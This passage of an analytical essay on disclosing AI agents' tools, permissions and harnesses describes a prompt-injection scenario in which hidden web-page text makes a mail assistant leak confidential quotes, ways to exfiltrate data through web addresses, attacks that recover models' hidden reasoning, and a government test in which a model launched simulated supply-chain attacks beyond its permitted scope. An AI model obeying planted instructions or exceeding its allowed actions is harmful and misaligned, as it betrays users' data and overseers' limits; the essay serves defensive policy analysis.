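where E is the evidence, F the minimum performance, V the conditions under which the profile remains valid, and I the details of who issued it, for which system and by what method.

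For the purchasing manager's assistant, T might be T2, at which a person approves every material action, and O might be correspondence with existing suppliers. A⁺ could include reading and sending mail, A⁻ could include deleting it, and C could include a filter on recipients. Each of these claims can fail separately. The claim about T fails if the approval logs show that she reflexively clicks "yes" to everything. The claim about A⁻ fails if the credential would permit deletion, even if the assistant has never deleted a message. The claim about C fails if the filter is documented but missing from the running system.

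A profile starts as the company's own assertion. It moves up one level when the company tests the deployment in its own environment, and another when an independent assessor runs the same tests. New tools or wider credentials can void the profile. The proposal is a working draft from September 2026, and it is not yet clear that banks can produce these profiles at a reasonable cost.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) focuses on what agents do once they are running and assesses three measures. Agent identifiers show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring can flag or stop an action as it happens, and activity logs keep a record for later investigation. The paper analyses these options and how they could reduce privacy, but does not test them on a working product.

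The proposals overlap less than their names suggest.

| | Capability | Permission | Approval rule | Observed use | Main readers | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Index | Yes | In general terms | Usually the default | No | Researchers, policymakers and the public | 30 products, from public information |
| AgentRiskBOM | Partly, through the tools | Yes | Yes | Only whether logs exist | Security reviewers | 13 open-source agents |
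| Policy Cards | No | Yes, if the harness enforces them | Yes | What to log | Operators, auditors and the agent itself | Written examples in three fields |
| Agent Reliability Profiles | Partly, through tests | Yes | Yes | Through test runs and approval logs | Banks, their customers and regulators | Working draft |
| *Visibility into AI Agents* | No | No | No | Yes | Policymakers and companies that deploy or host agents | Analysis only |

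The Agent Index, the survey by Staufer and colleagues, has the widest coverage of real products. But it describes the most capable version that a customer could readily set up, so it can't show what a particular company has switched on. AgentRiskBOM and the profiles can show this, but only if the company fills them in honestly.

### A disclosure for three tools

The purchasing manager's assistant can also fetch web pages. Back from her holiday, she has relaxed the approval rule so that the assistant asks only before it writes to somebody new. A disclosure for its three tools might look like this, with invented details:

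| | Read mail | Fetch a web page | Send mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data read | All messages and attachments in her mailbox, including what other people wrote | The content of any public page | The draft and any files attached to it |
| Effects | None in the mailbox | The site's operator receives the web address requested | The recipient gets a message in her name |
| Reversible? | No, because the text has gone to the model provider | No, because the site can keep a record of the request | No |
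| Credential scope | Read one mailbox | None needed | Send from one account to any recipient |
| Approval rule | Never asks | Never asks | Asks before writing to anyone she hasn't written to before |
| Operator | The mail company | The assistant's developer | The mail company |
| Version | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Log | Which messages it opened, for 90 days | Full web addresses, for 90 days | Recipient, text and any approval, for one year |

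A developer could easily get the row on reversibility wrong by calling reading mail reversible because it changes nothing in the mailbox. In the AP story, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto points out that users can withdraw an agent's access later, but there is "no taking back" what it has already seen.

The credential for sending mail lets the assistant write to anybody. Only the harness enforces the rule that it must ask for approval of new recipients. If the harness has a bug, or the manager clicks "always allow", the credential won't stop a message to a stranger. A disclosure that gave only the approval rule would make the assistant look more restricted than it is.

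Readers also need to know how strong the evidence for each entry is, since connectors don't always do what their descriptions claim. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates 40 features of an agent, such as whether it controls consequential actions, and separately records the strength of the evidence for each rating, on a scale from documentation to independent testing. The ratings determine a level from zero to seven stripes, and levels above two require evidence from actual runs.

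Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public repositories, using only code and documentation. Seventeen agents earned one stripe and one earned two. The other 12 remained undecided because the language models that judged them had not seen the necessary files. When the judges assessed the same evidence again, 27 of 30 results stayed the same, but when the researchers changed which evidence the judges saw, only 11 of 22 stayed the same. The researchers revised their rules after seeing the first results and have not yet validated the levels, so the stripes aren't a reliable guide to these 30 agents. The test with changed evidence is more useful because it suggests that a developer who chooses which documents to hand over can affect the result considerably.

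### When harmless tools combine

Suppose the purchasing manager asks her assistant to check a supplier's current price for a part and answer the supplier's latest email. The task could go wrong as follows:

1. The assistant searches her mail for earlier prices and reads confidential quotes from two competing suppliers.
2. It fetches the supplier's web page. The page contains a line in white text on a white background, which asks AI assistants to include any competing quotes so that the supplier can match them.
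3. The model treats the line as part of the task and puts the quotes in its reply.
4. The harness checks the approval rule. She has written to this supplier before, so the harness sends the message without asking her.

Every entry in the disclosure was accurate, and each tool worked as described. The leak came from the combination of access to private data, content an outsider controlled, and a way to send data out. Willison calls this the "lethal trifecta".

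Removing one of the tools wouldn't necessarily prevent a leak. Anybody can email the manager, so her mailbox contains outsiders' text as well as private data, and the assistant could leak the quotes with the two mail tools alone. It could also leak them without the tool for sending mail. A planted instruction could make the model request a web page whose address includes the quotes, and the site's operator could then read them in the server's log.

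Robb's case has the same structure, but no attacker. Muse had his address, a buyer asked for it in a message, and Muse could reply.

A developer can't describe every combination of tools separately. With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2) ordered triples, meaning ways to use three different tools in order. Order matters because an assistant can leak a quote only after reading it. Twenty tools give 190 pairs and 6,840 ordered triples. Hsu and colleagues mention an internal platform at the payments company Stripe that connects an agent to more than a thousand skills and tools. A thousand tools would give about 997 million ordered triples.

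It's more practical to disclose data flows by class. For each tool, the developer answers whether it can bring in private data, whether it can bring in content that outsiders control, and whether it can send data out. Twenty tools then need 60 answers. The assistant with three tools needs nine:

| | Private data in | Outsiders' content in | Data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | No |
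| Fetch a web page | No | Yes | Yes, in the web address |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" in all three columns means a leak is possible unless something blocks it. The developer can then state where private data may go: "Text from your mail can reach people you have written to before, and any website, without your approval. It can reach other people only if you approve." Few buyers would work out from a list of tools that text from their mail could reach any website without their approval.

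Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is a design rule based on Willison's idea. Broadly, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session unless a person supervises it or there is another reliable check. A developer could disclose which of the three its product leaves out. Many useful mail assistants need all three, however, and their safety then depends on the quality of the supervision.

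The classes are also coarse. They show that private data could leave, but not whether it did in a given run. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes GAAP, a prototype that traces private data through a run and checks outgoing calls for disclosures the user hasn't permitted. As a precaution, it treats everything an outside service returns as private. It also relies on users to keep private data out of their prompts, which many will forget to do. A harness of this kind could enforce a published statement about data flows.

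Some companies don't have a fixed list of tools to classify. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform. For such platforms, they propose a limit on what any agent may do, such as a rule that no session can reach data outside its authorised context. A single counterexample would refute the claim that the limit holds, so a tester could look for one without examining every agent.

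### What each audience needs

The full table for 20 tools would have 160 entries. A security team may want all of them, but other readers have narrower questions.

| Audience | What it has to decide | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to connect a service, and when to let the assistant act alone | What the assistant can reach, what it will do without asking, where data can go, how to stop it, and a record of what it did |
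| Deploying business | Which credentials to issue and which safeguards to add | Every tool's full entry, the data flows, changes between versions, and traces it can export |
| Affected outsider | Whether to rely on a message, and whom to contact about it | That software wrote it, on whose behalf, and how to reach a person |
| Assessor | Whether the developer's claims are true | The exact configuration, the tool definitions and permissions, a way to run tests, and the traces |
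| Public | Which products to trust, avoid or regulate | Default settings, classes of data and action, test results, and serious incidents |

The proposals above mostly neglect people outside the system whom it affects. TechRadar reports that the man who wanted Robb's keyboard drove for 30 minutes and was falsely told that Robb was at home. A list of Muse's permissions would not have helped him, but a notice in the chat that an AI agent was answering for Robb might have prompted him to ask for confirmation before setting out.

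Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech, quoted by KSL, notes that an agent with access to someone's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, though they may never have agreed to it. Meta states that when Muse comes across information about people who don't use it, Meta doesn't link that information to a Meta account or store it in a way that would reasonably let the company identify them. The statement doesn't cover what Muse may pass on to others on its user's behalf.

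Disclosing everything to everyone would create new problems. A supplier who knew that the assistant never asks for approval before answering existing contacts would know how to exploit it. The manager's traces contain other people's letters and should not be published, though the developer could publish totals, such as how often users reject a proposed message. Her employer may need the full traces after an incident, but would have a weaker case for reading them every day.

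### Notices that people will read

People rarely read long notices. Felt and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), studied the permission lists that Android then showed before installing an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to them. In an online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

Meta's executives told Axios that users who must approve every small action may start to approve requests without thinking. This is a fair reason to let an agent carry out low-risk tasks without asking, as Muse does. But the developer then has to decide in advance which actions are low risk, and Robb's address was wrongly treated as low risk.

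Familiar problems seem to persist with agents. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a 2025 user study, found that people still grant more access than necessary and become less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes mistakes. Robb did the same when he disconnected Muse, but the buyer already had his address.

Shorter formats help people understand a notice. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on privacy documents, describes "nutrition labels" by Kelley and colleagues that put an organisation's main privacy practices in a standard table. Readers understood the labels faster than full privacy policies and found them more pleasant to read. Apple and Google have since introduced similar labels in their app stores. The findings don't show that labels lead people to choose safer apps, or that the labels are true.

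A label also describes an app in general, while an agent's permissions differ between users and can change during a conversation. It is therefore better suited to stable facts, such as whether an assistant can send private data to websites. The approval rule needs a notice at the moment when the user is about to change it. For the purchasing manager, thirty words would cover the main points:

```
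This assistant can read all your mail.
It can email anyone you have written to before without asking you.
Emails and web pages from strangers can influence what it sends.
```

Below this text, the harness could offer "ask every time", "allow for today" and "always allow", and show a sample of the messages it would send without asking. In Robb's case, a sample would have included his address. Nobody has tested this design, and some people would still accept it without reading, but it describes consequences, whereas Android's old lists named technical permissions.

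Software could also answer some permission requests for the user. The 2025 study trained a model to predict which permissions a person would grant, and 94.4% of the model's confident predictions were right. Without a record of the person's earlier choices, its accuracy was 66.9%. An error in about one of 18 confident predictions might be acceptable for reading a calendar, but not for giving out a home address. Users would also see fewer requests, so they would need another way to find out what the software had allowed for them.

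The maker of the operating system can notify users without relying on the agent's developer. On 2 October 2026 Apple announced new controls for Macs because, it said, agents were getting broad access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". Such controls can limit which files and apps an agent opens on the Mac, but they can't show what happens to the data after it reaches a virtual computer in Meta's cloud.

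## The case for secrecy and the objections to it

Developers have good reasons to keep some facts about their agents secret. A harness costs money to build, attackers could exploit a list of its weaknesses, and traces contain other people's correspondence. But each of the five main arguments for secrecy covers fewer facts than developers withhold. An argument for withholding a prompt's wording doesn't justify withholding the list of permissions, and developers with a reason not to publish a trace still need a separate reason to refuse it to an assessor.

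### Commercial value

At its strongest, the commercial argument runs as follows:

1. A good harness takes money and skill to build, and rivals could copy it from its prompts, tool definitions and traces.
2. Rivals can also train their own models on an agent's outputs, which lets them copy its abilities without understanding the harness at all.
3. A developer can't reliably tell a rival with a false name from an ordinary customer, so anything it shows customers it also shows rivals.
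4. Developers should therefore withhold prompts, tool definitions and traces from customers as well as from the public.

Anthropic apparently designed its decoy tools to spoil distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation is often legitimate. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, separates authorised distillation from the adversarial kind, which often breaks the developer's terms of use. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI offers its business customers distillation tools. It adds that someone copying a model can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

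Laboratories published considerable evidence of copying in 2026, much of it about agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax had over 13 million of these, aimed at coding by agents and the use and coordination of tools. Moonshot had 3.4 million, partly on the same subjects, and DeepSeek had 150,000, mostly on reasoning and grading. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

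OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes attempts to extract "protected reasoning", the internal record a model makes while it works through a task. OpenAI gives customers this record only as an encrypted block. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that one method was to take the encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model in another to decrypt it. OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from over 4,000 users during two days in July, but said they had not necessarily succeeded. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that by November OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

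Rivals seem to want agents' outputs, and customers with false names are a real problem, but the size of the loss is much less certain. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that US officials estimate it at billions of dollars in annual profit, but the figure comes from one anonymous person who had seen the findings.

Nearly all of this evidence also comes from companies with an interest in the conclusion. Anthropic identified who was behind the campaigns mainly from request metadata and network data that outsiders can't inspect, and it used the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Moonshot has denied that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejects the accusations. Computer Weekly's *US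 artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the accusers have also been accused of training on other people's work without permission. Their possible hypocrisy doesn't affect whether disclosure makes copying easier.

The argument is weakest when it is extended from a model's outputs to descriptions of an agent. What a copied model can do depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains, according to the Frontier Model Forum, which is why the campaigns needed millions of exchanges. A published page that lists an agent's tools, permissions and approval rules contains no outputs to train on. A rival could learn something about the product's design from the page, but could learn most of it by opening an account and using the agent.

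The arguments for and against secrecy are more evenly balanced for prompts and tool definitions. Anthropic had to write and test thousands of words of instructions on how Claude should search, and a rival could save time by copying them. But OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some of this text, so they evidently think some copying is tolerable.

The commercial argument for secrecy is strongest for the model's exact reasoning, and OpenAI has tested how much that reasoning helps in training another model. *Combatting adversarial distillation* (OpenAI, 20 November 2026) describes an experiment with copies of one "student" model. Some learned from what users normally see, which is final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and tool interactions, while others had access to the exact reasoning. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports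 that the students with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After a further round, they did better only when they could use the most computing power that OpenAI tested. With less computing power, the other students did better.

OpenAI concludes that hiding the exact reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous cyber skills. That conclusion seems fair, though the advantage was smaller than one might expect. The experiment does not support hiding tool calls, because OpenAI counted them among the things users normally see.

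Instructions to subagents fall somewhere between reasoning and tool calls. They are model outputs, and a rival could use them to teach a model how to divide up a job. Preventing that is a serious reason to encrypt them, though OpenAI has not confirmed that it was the company's reason. But the encryption also hides the instructions from every honest customer who wants to know why a subagent broke the tests.

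A developer could instead show readable instructions only to customers whose identity it has checked. Anthropic has strengthened its checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that copiers had most often exploited. Such checks would not stop all copying, because Tom's Hardware reports that copiers also buy conversation logs from legitimate accounts. They would make copying slower and more expensive while still letting verified customers read the instructions.

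Hiding text doesn't always keep it from copiers. In an internal OpenAI test, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt in an average of 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. So before the improvement, a determined copier could quite possibly read reasoning that was hidden from customers who followed the rules. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence, from the company's own measurements, that new methods cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that these safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning.

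### Security

1. An attacker who knows an agent's tools, permissions and safeguards can plan an attack instead of guessing.
2. Agents read text from strangers, and nobody has a completely reliable defence against planted instructions, so even a little help could let an attack through.
3. Developers should therefore keep tools, permissions and safeguards secret.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, gives examples in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* of how a leaked system prompt can help attackers. In one, the prompt reveals which type of database a tool uses, so an attacker can write malicious commands for that database. In another, a bank chatbot's system prompt gives a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and an attacker who learns the limit looks for a way around it.

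Yet OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Suppose the bank's limit exists only in the prompt. An attacker might get the model to ignore it, and could discover it without a leak by requesting larger and larger transfers. If the bank's payment server rejects any transfer above $5,000, knowing the limit helps the attacker very little. OWASP therefore recommends that developers enforce such rules outside the model and keep passwords out of the prompt.

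Cryptographers have followed a similar rule, now called *Kerckhoffs's principle*, since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A system that thousands of people use is hard to keep secret, and an army can change a stolen key in minutes but needs much longer to replace the whole system.

In an agent, credentials and private signing keys correspond to the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, and the tools, permissions and approval rules correspond to the rest of the cipher. If a credential opens only one mailbox, an attacker who reads this on a website still can't open a second one.

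The comparison with ciphers is limited because a good cipher rests on mathematics that nobody knows how to break, while a language model may follow a planted instruction that it resisted yesterday. The purchasing manager's approval rule, for example, is safer if suppliers don't know it. Secrecy can therefore protect an imperfect safeguard for a while when it is hard to replace.

One such case is a flaw that the developer hasn't fixed yet. According to Tom's Hardware, independent researchers found in early July 2026 that they could give a frontier model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which then wrote it out in plain text. The method worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers told the companies, found that the attacks no longer worked, and dated their paper 10 August. Publishing the method in July would have made it available to anyone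 trying to copy the models. But the campaign that OpenAI detected that month was already trying something similar, so secrecy gave the companies less time than the researchers might have hoped.

Secrecy also makes detection thresholds harder to evade. Anthropic says it looks for repetitive prompts and coordinated activity across many accounts, which is useful to know. If it also published the number of similar prompts that triggers a review, copiers would stay just below it. Without the number, they have to experiment, and their experiments may expose them.

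The security argument applies to credentials, unfixed flaws, detection thresholds and individual customers' settings, but not to the general list of tools and permissions, which defenders need too. For example, a business that learns its calendar credential can delete events may ask for a narrower one. OWASP stops short of recommending publication and prefers to keep the permission structure out of the prompt. But a developer that enforces permissions outside the prompt risks much less by publishing them.

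### Privacy

1. Traces contain mail, documents and messages, often from people who never used the agent.
2. Nobody can take back a published trace, and someone may still be recognisable in it after the developer removes the names.
3. Developers should therefore not publish traces, and should keep as few as they can.

The argument holds for publication, because a colleague who read the trace of the moved meeting could recognise Dana from the day, the time and the budget review, even without her name.

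The privacy argument for secrecy doesn't apply to a system's configuration, because a list of tools and permissions contains no one's private correspondence. Dutta and Moharir designed their inventory of agents so that companies could complete it without exposing raw prompts, confidential documents or proprietary traces. They expected that an inventory requiring full prompts and raw credentials would fail in practice.

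Privacy is also a poor reason to keep a trace from the user whose request produced it. The Decoder finds it just as plausible that OpenAI encrypts delegated instructions to protect privacy as to prevent copying. But OpenAI could leave a readable copy on the customer's own machine without storing anything itself. That machine already holds the original request and the files the agents changed.

Privacy is sometimes a reason for more disclosure. Tom's Hardware describes a report in which Anthropic accuses Moonshot of passing almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is true, people who thought they were using a Moonshot product were sending their text to a different company in another country. They could not have learned this from a product that hid its data flows.

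Keeping few traces, as advised, makes incidents harder to investigate. Many agents keep poor records anyway. Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents on whether someone could reconstruct an incident, based on their logs, protection against tampering, retention periods and similar features. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer from a collection of documents averaged 21.0. A company could reduce the conflict between secrecy and investigation by keeping traces for a fixed period, restricting who may open them and recording each time someone does.

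### Valid testing

1. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include any test that somebody has published.
2. A model that has seen a test's questions can answer them well without being better at the task.
3. Testers should therefore keep the details of their tests secret.

Suppose a tester writes 200 emails with planted instructions, and an agent obeys 40 of them. The tester publishes all 200, and the agent's next version obeys only 4. The agent may have become better at resisting planted instructions, or its model may just have learned to recognise these emails. The tester can find out by writing 200 new ones. If the agent obeys 38 of those, it has hardly improved.

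Both premises are sound, but "the details" covers too much. Evaluators need to protect the questions and answers, but they can disclose the number of questions, the kind of attack, the agent's exact configuration and the results. Readers can't interpret a score without these. For example, OKdiario reports that OpenAI used six attacking models and two kinds of attack in its extraction tests. With that information, readers can make some sense of the fall from 54.0% to 0.2% without seeing the wording of any attack.

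A tester can also let people check a secret test later. Before running the test, the tester computes a hash of the questions and publishes it, then releases the questions when the test is retired. Anyone can then hash the questions and confirm that the tester didn't replace them after seeing the results. In the meantime, a few sample questions would show readers what the test is like.

A developer that keeps its test secret from outsiders can still adjust its agent until the agent passes. To prevent this, someone else has to keep the questions secret from the developer. The argument that secrecy keeps tests valid therefore supports independent testing more than it supports secrecy by developers.

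### Usability

1. People have limited attention, and most ignore long notices.
2. A long list can hide the one entry that matters.
3. Products should therefore show their users less.

The studies of Android permissions and the complaints about terminals flooded with output support both premises, but the conclusion follows only for what a product shows first. When Anthropic restored Claude Code's file paths in verbose mode, users who liked the short count lost nothing. Neither an assessor nor a business with software that searches traces needs a short version.

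Usability can't explain why delegation messages are encrypted, since users never had to open the log. It also doesn't justify every summary, because whoever writes a summary decides what is important enough to include, and a developer may prefer one that makes the agent look harmless.

### Which reasons hold against which readers

Publishing a text makes it permanently available to every attacker and competitor. An assessor is a single reader who can sign a confidentiality agreement and work with a sample. A sample of 500 traces would amount to one for every 32,000 exchanges in the campaigns that Anthropic reported. The assessor could still leak the traces or lose them to a hacker, but a rival would gain little from so few.

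The table shows the strongest reason that remains for withholding each item from each reader.

| | The public | The customer | An assessor under a confidentiality agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, default permissions and approval rules | None | None | None |
| One customer's settings | Security | None | None, if the customer agrees |
| Credentials and private keys | Security | Security, except for its own credentials | Security, since test credentials will do |
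| Wording of prompts and tool definitions | Commercial value, weakly | Commercial value, weakly | None |
| Exact reasoning | Commercial value | Commercial value | None for a small sample |
| Instructions to subagents | Privacy and commercial value | Commercial value, at the customer's expense | None for a small sample |
| Other parts of traces | Privacy | None for its own runs | Privacy, so the developer may remove some personal data |
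| Unfixed flaws and detection thresholds | Security | Security, but it may need a warning | None, if the assessor can keep them safe |
| Test questions | Valid testing | Valid testing | None, if it doesn't pass them on |

### Will the market force disclosure?

A developer might reply that nobody needs to demand disclosure, because buyers will penalize developers who stay silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom formalized this idea in separate papers in 1981.

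Suppose the quality of agents is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows the quality of its own agent and can prove it, and it earns whatever buyers believe the agent is worth. If every developer is silent, buyers assume each agent is of average quality, 50. Developers with agents above 50 then gain by disclosing their quality. Once they do, buyers realise that the agents of silent developers are between 0 and 50, and lower their estimate to 25. Developers with agents between 25 and 50 then disclose too, and this continues until only the developer of the worst agent is silent, so buyers are right to treat silence as a sign of low quality.

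Disclosure usually costs something, however. Suppose it costs 10 points, and let *t* be the quality below which developers stay silent. Buyers who reason correctly value a silent agent at *t*/2, the average of everything between 0 and *t*. A developer exactly at *t* earns the same either way, so

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 20.

Every developer below 20 stays silent, and buyers correctly value their agents at 10 on average.

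Now suppose buyers draw no conclusion from silence and assume a silent agent is average, at 50. A developer discloses only if its agent's quality minus 10 is more than 50, so every developer with an agent below 60 stays silent. The silent agents are worth 30 on average, so buyers overestimate them by 20 points.

If only half of the buyers draw the right conclusion and a developer earns the average of all buyers' estimates, the result is in between. The table shows the quality below which developers stay silent.

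| Cost of disclosure | All buyers are sceptical of silence | Half are | None are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 | 47 | 60 |
| 25 | 50 | 67 | 75 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the model, the arguments for secrecy appear as a cost of disclosure. That cost is lower if a developer can disclose its permissions without revealing its prompts. If it fell from 10 to 0, almost all developers would disclose to sceptical buyers, but only half would disclose to trusting ones.

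How people interpret silence is therefore crucial. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender revealed nothing, unless they had repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and they withheld more when they expected to gain more from silence.

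The experiment used a simple game, so it can't show how buyers of agents behave. A large company with a security team is probably more sceptical than a student in a laboratory. But buyers of agents rarely get the repeated feedback that helped the receivers. If an assistant leaks a confidential quote to a supplier, the manager may never find out, let alone connect the leak to the test results that the developer didn't publish.

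The market for agents also differs from the model in ways that make it easier for developers to stay silent. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in their survey (83%). The model produces that much silence only with a disclosure cost of about 42 points if buyers are sceptical, or 33 if they are trusting. Both figures are very high for publishing results that a developer already has, so some of the model's other assumptions are probably false. Some developers may not know their agents' quality because they haven't tested them. Others may know it but be unable to prove it to buyers who can't see which tools the agent used. Buyers also want different things, so a permission that attracts one may put off another.

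A column on the problem in VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. A large buyer can do something similar. If a hospital announced that it would score every unanswered question about an agent as zero, a developer with a disclosure cost of 10 would gain by answering if its quality was above 10.

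## What an outside assessor can conclude when tools are hidden

A hospital that gets no answers from an agent's developer can hire an assessor to test the agent. Suppose she opens an account, sends the agent 500 emails with planted instructions, and finds that it obeys 10 of them. Her 2% result is for the configuration she tested, but the hospital will use a different one, with its own credentials and connectors and whatever version the developer offers by then.

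To rely on the 2%, the hospital needs an argument like this:

1. The assessor tested configuration X, which obeyed 2% of the planted instructions.
2. The hospital will use configuration Y.
3. X and Y differ only in the ways on a given list.
4. No difference on the list would change the result enough to matter.
5. The hospital can therefore expect a rate of about 2%.

The test itself supports only the first premise. The others depend on facts about the product, and the developer holds most of those.

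| What goes wrong | Premise that fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't disclose a tool, permission or safeguard | The list of differences is complete | The assessor can't list a difference she doesn't know about |
| The test differs from the product in a known way, such as having its safeguards off | No difference matters | Somebody has to show this separately |
| The test environment had other permissions than its documents stated | The assessor tested X | She tested something else |
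| The developer changes the product after the test | The hospital will use Y | Y was the right description only on the day of the test |

In their profiles for banks, Hsu and colleagues tie each claim to one deployment. They point out that an agent in a sandbox with read-only credentials poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. They want changes sorted by whether they void a result, require a partial retest or have no effect. An outside assessor can't sort changes that she doesn't know about.

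Some changes are public. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released Astra, its most capable model at the time. On 29 September it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Anyone who had tested Astra in a chat window earlier that month had tested the model underlying dots, but not the agents themselves.

### Two scores for the same model

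ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another.

The two harnesses differed in what information the model retained. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra chose which notes to carry forward, and ARC Prize could read them. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's context management, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests in a form ARC Prize couldn't read. It also used *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue from a shorter version.

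OpenAI had studied the effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI enabled retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

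The table shows Astra's scores, with the approximate cost of each run, at every level of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tried.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
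| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is just as clear at the same level, at 36 points on max and 45 on high. With reasoning off, Astra on OpenAI's adapter still beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. A reader who knew the model and the effort level, but not the harness, could be wrong about the score by up to 80 points.

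TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes an unfair but widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends testing with the adapter because ChatGPT and Codex use both settings. OpenAI obviously prefers the higher score, but its recommendation is sound for anyone assessing those products. The same reasoning applies to harmful abilities. An assessor who tested an agent's hacking skills on a bare harness might conclude that the product was much less dangerous than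 it is.

ARC Prize could measure the effect of the retained reasoning without reading it, because it knew the setting existed and could run the games with the setting on and off. An assessor can often work around this kind of secrecy, but not if nobody has told her that the setting exists.

### Astra without its classifiers

Before Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether the model would attack targets outside the limits of a security test. AISI placed Astra in simulations of difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of every tool call, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

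AISI looked for *supply-chain attacks*, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to OpenAI's card, Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was out of bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI excluded the internet more explicitly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports a higher rate from AISI's own publication later that month, with Astra completing an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The two sets of figures presumably come from different runs or ways of counting.

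AISI had switched off Astra's *cyber classifiers*, separate programs that try to detect and block hacking. OpenAI says it protects against misuse in several layers: it trains the model to refuse, puts classifiers around it, and later detects and disrupts abuse. The released product also has a monitor that checks for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools. AISI's result is therefore mainly about the model underneath these layers.

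The result is strong evidence against any claim that the model would never do this. The measured rate is not a rate for the released product, which has classifiers designed to block this behaviour. Even without the classifiers, changing the instructions reduced the rate thirtyfold, and every business that deploys Astra writes its own instructions.

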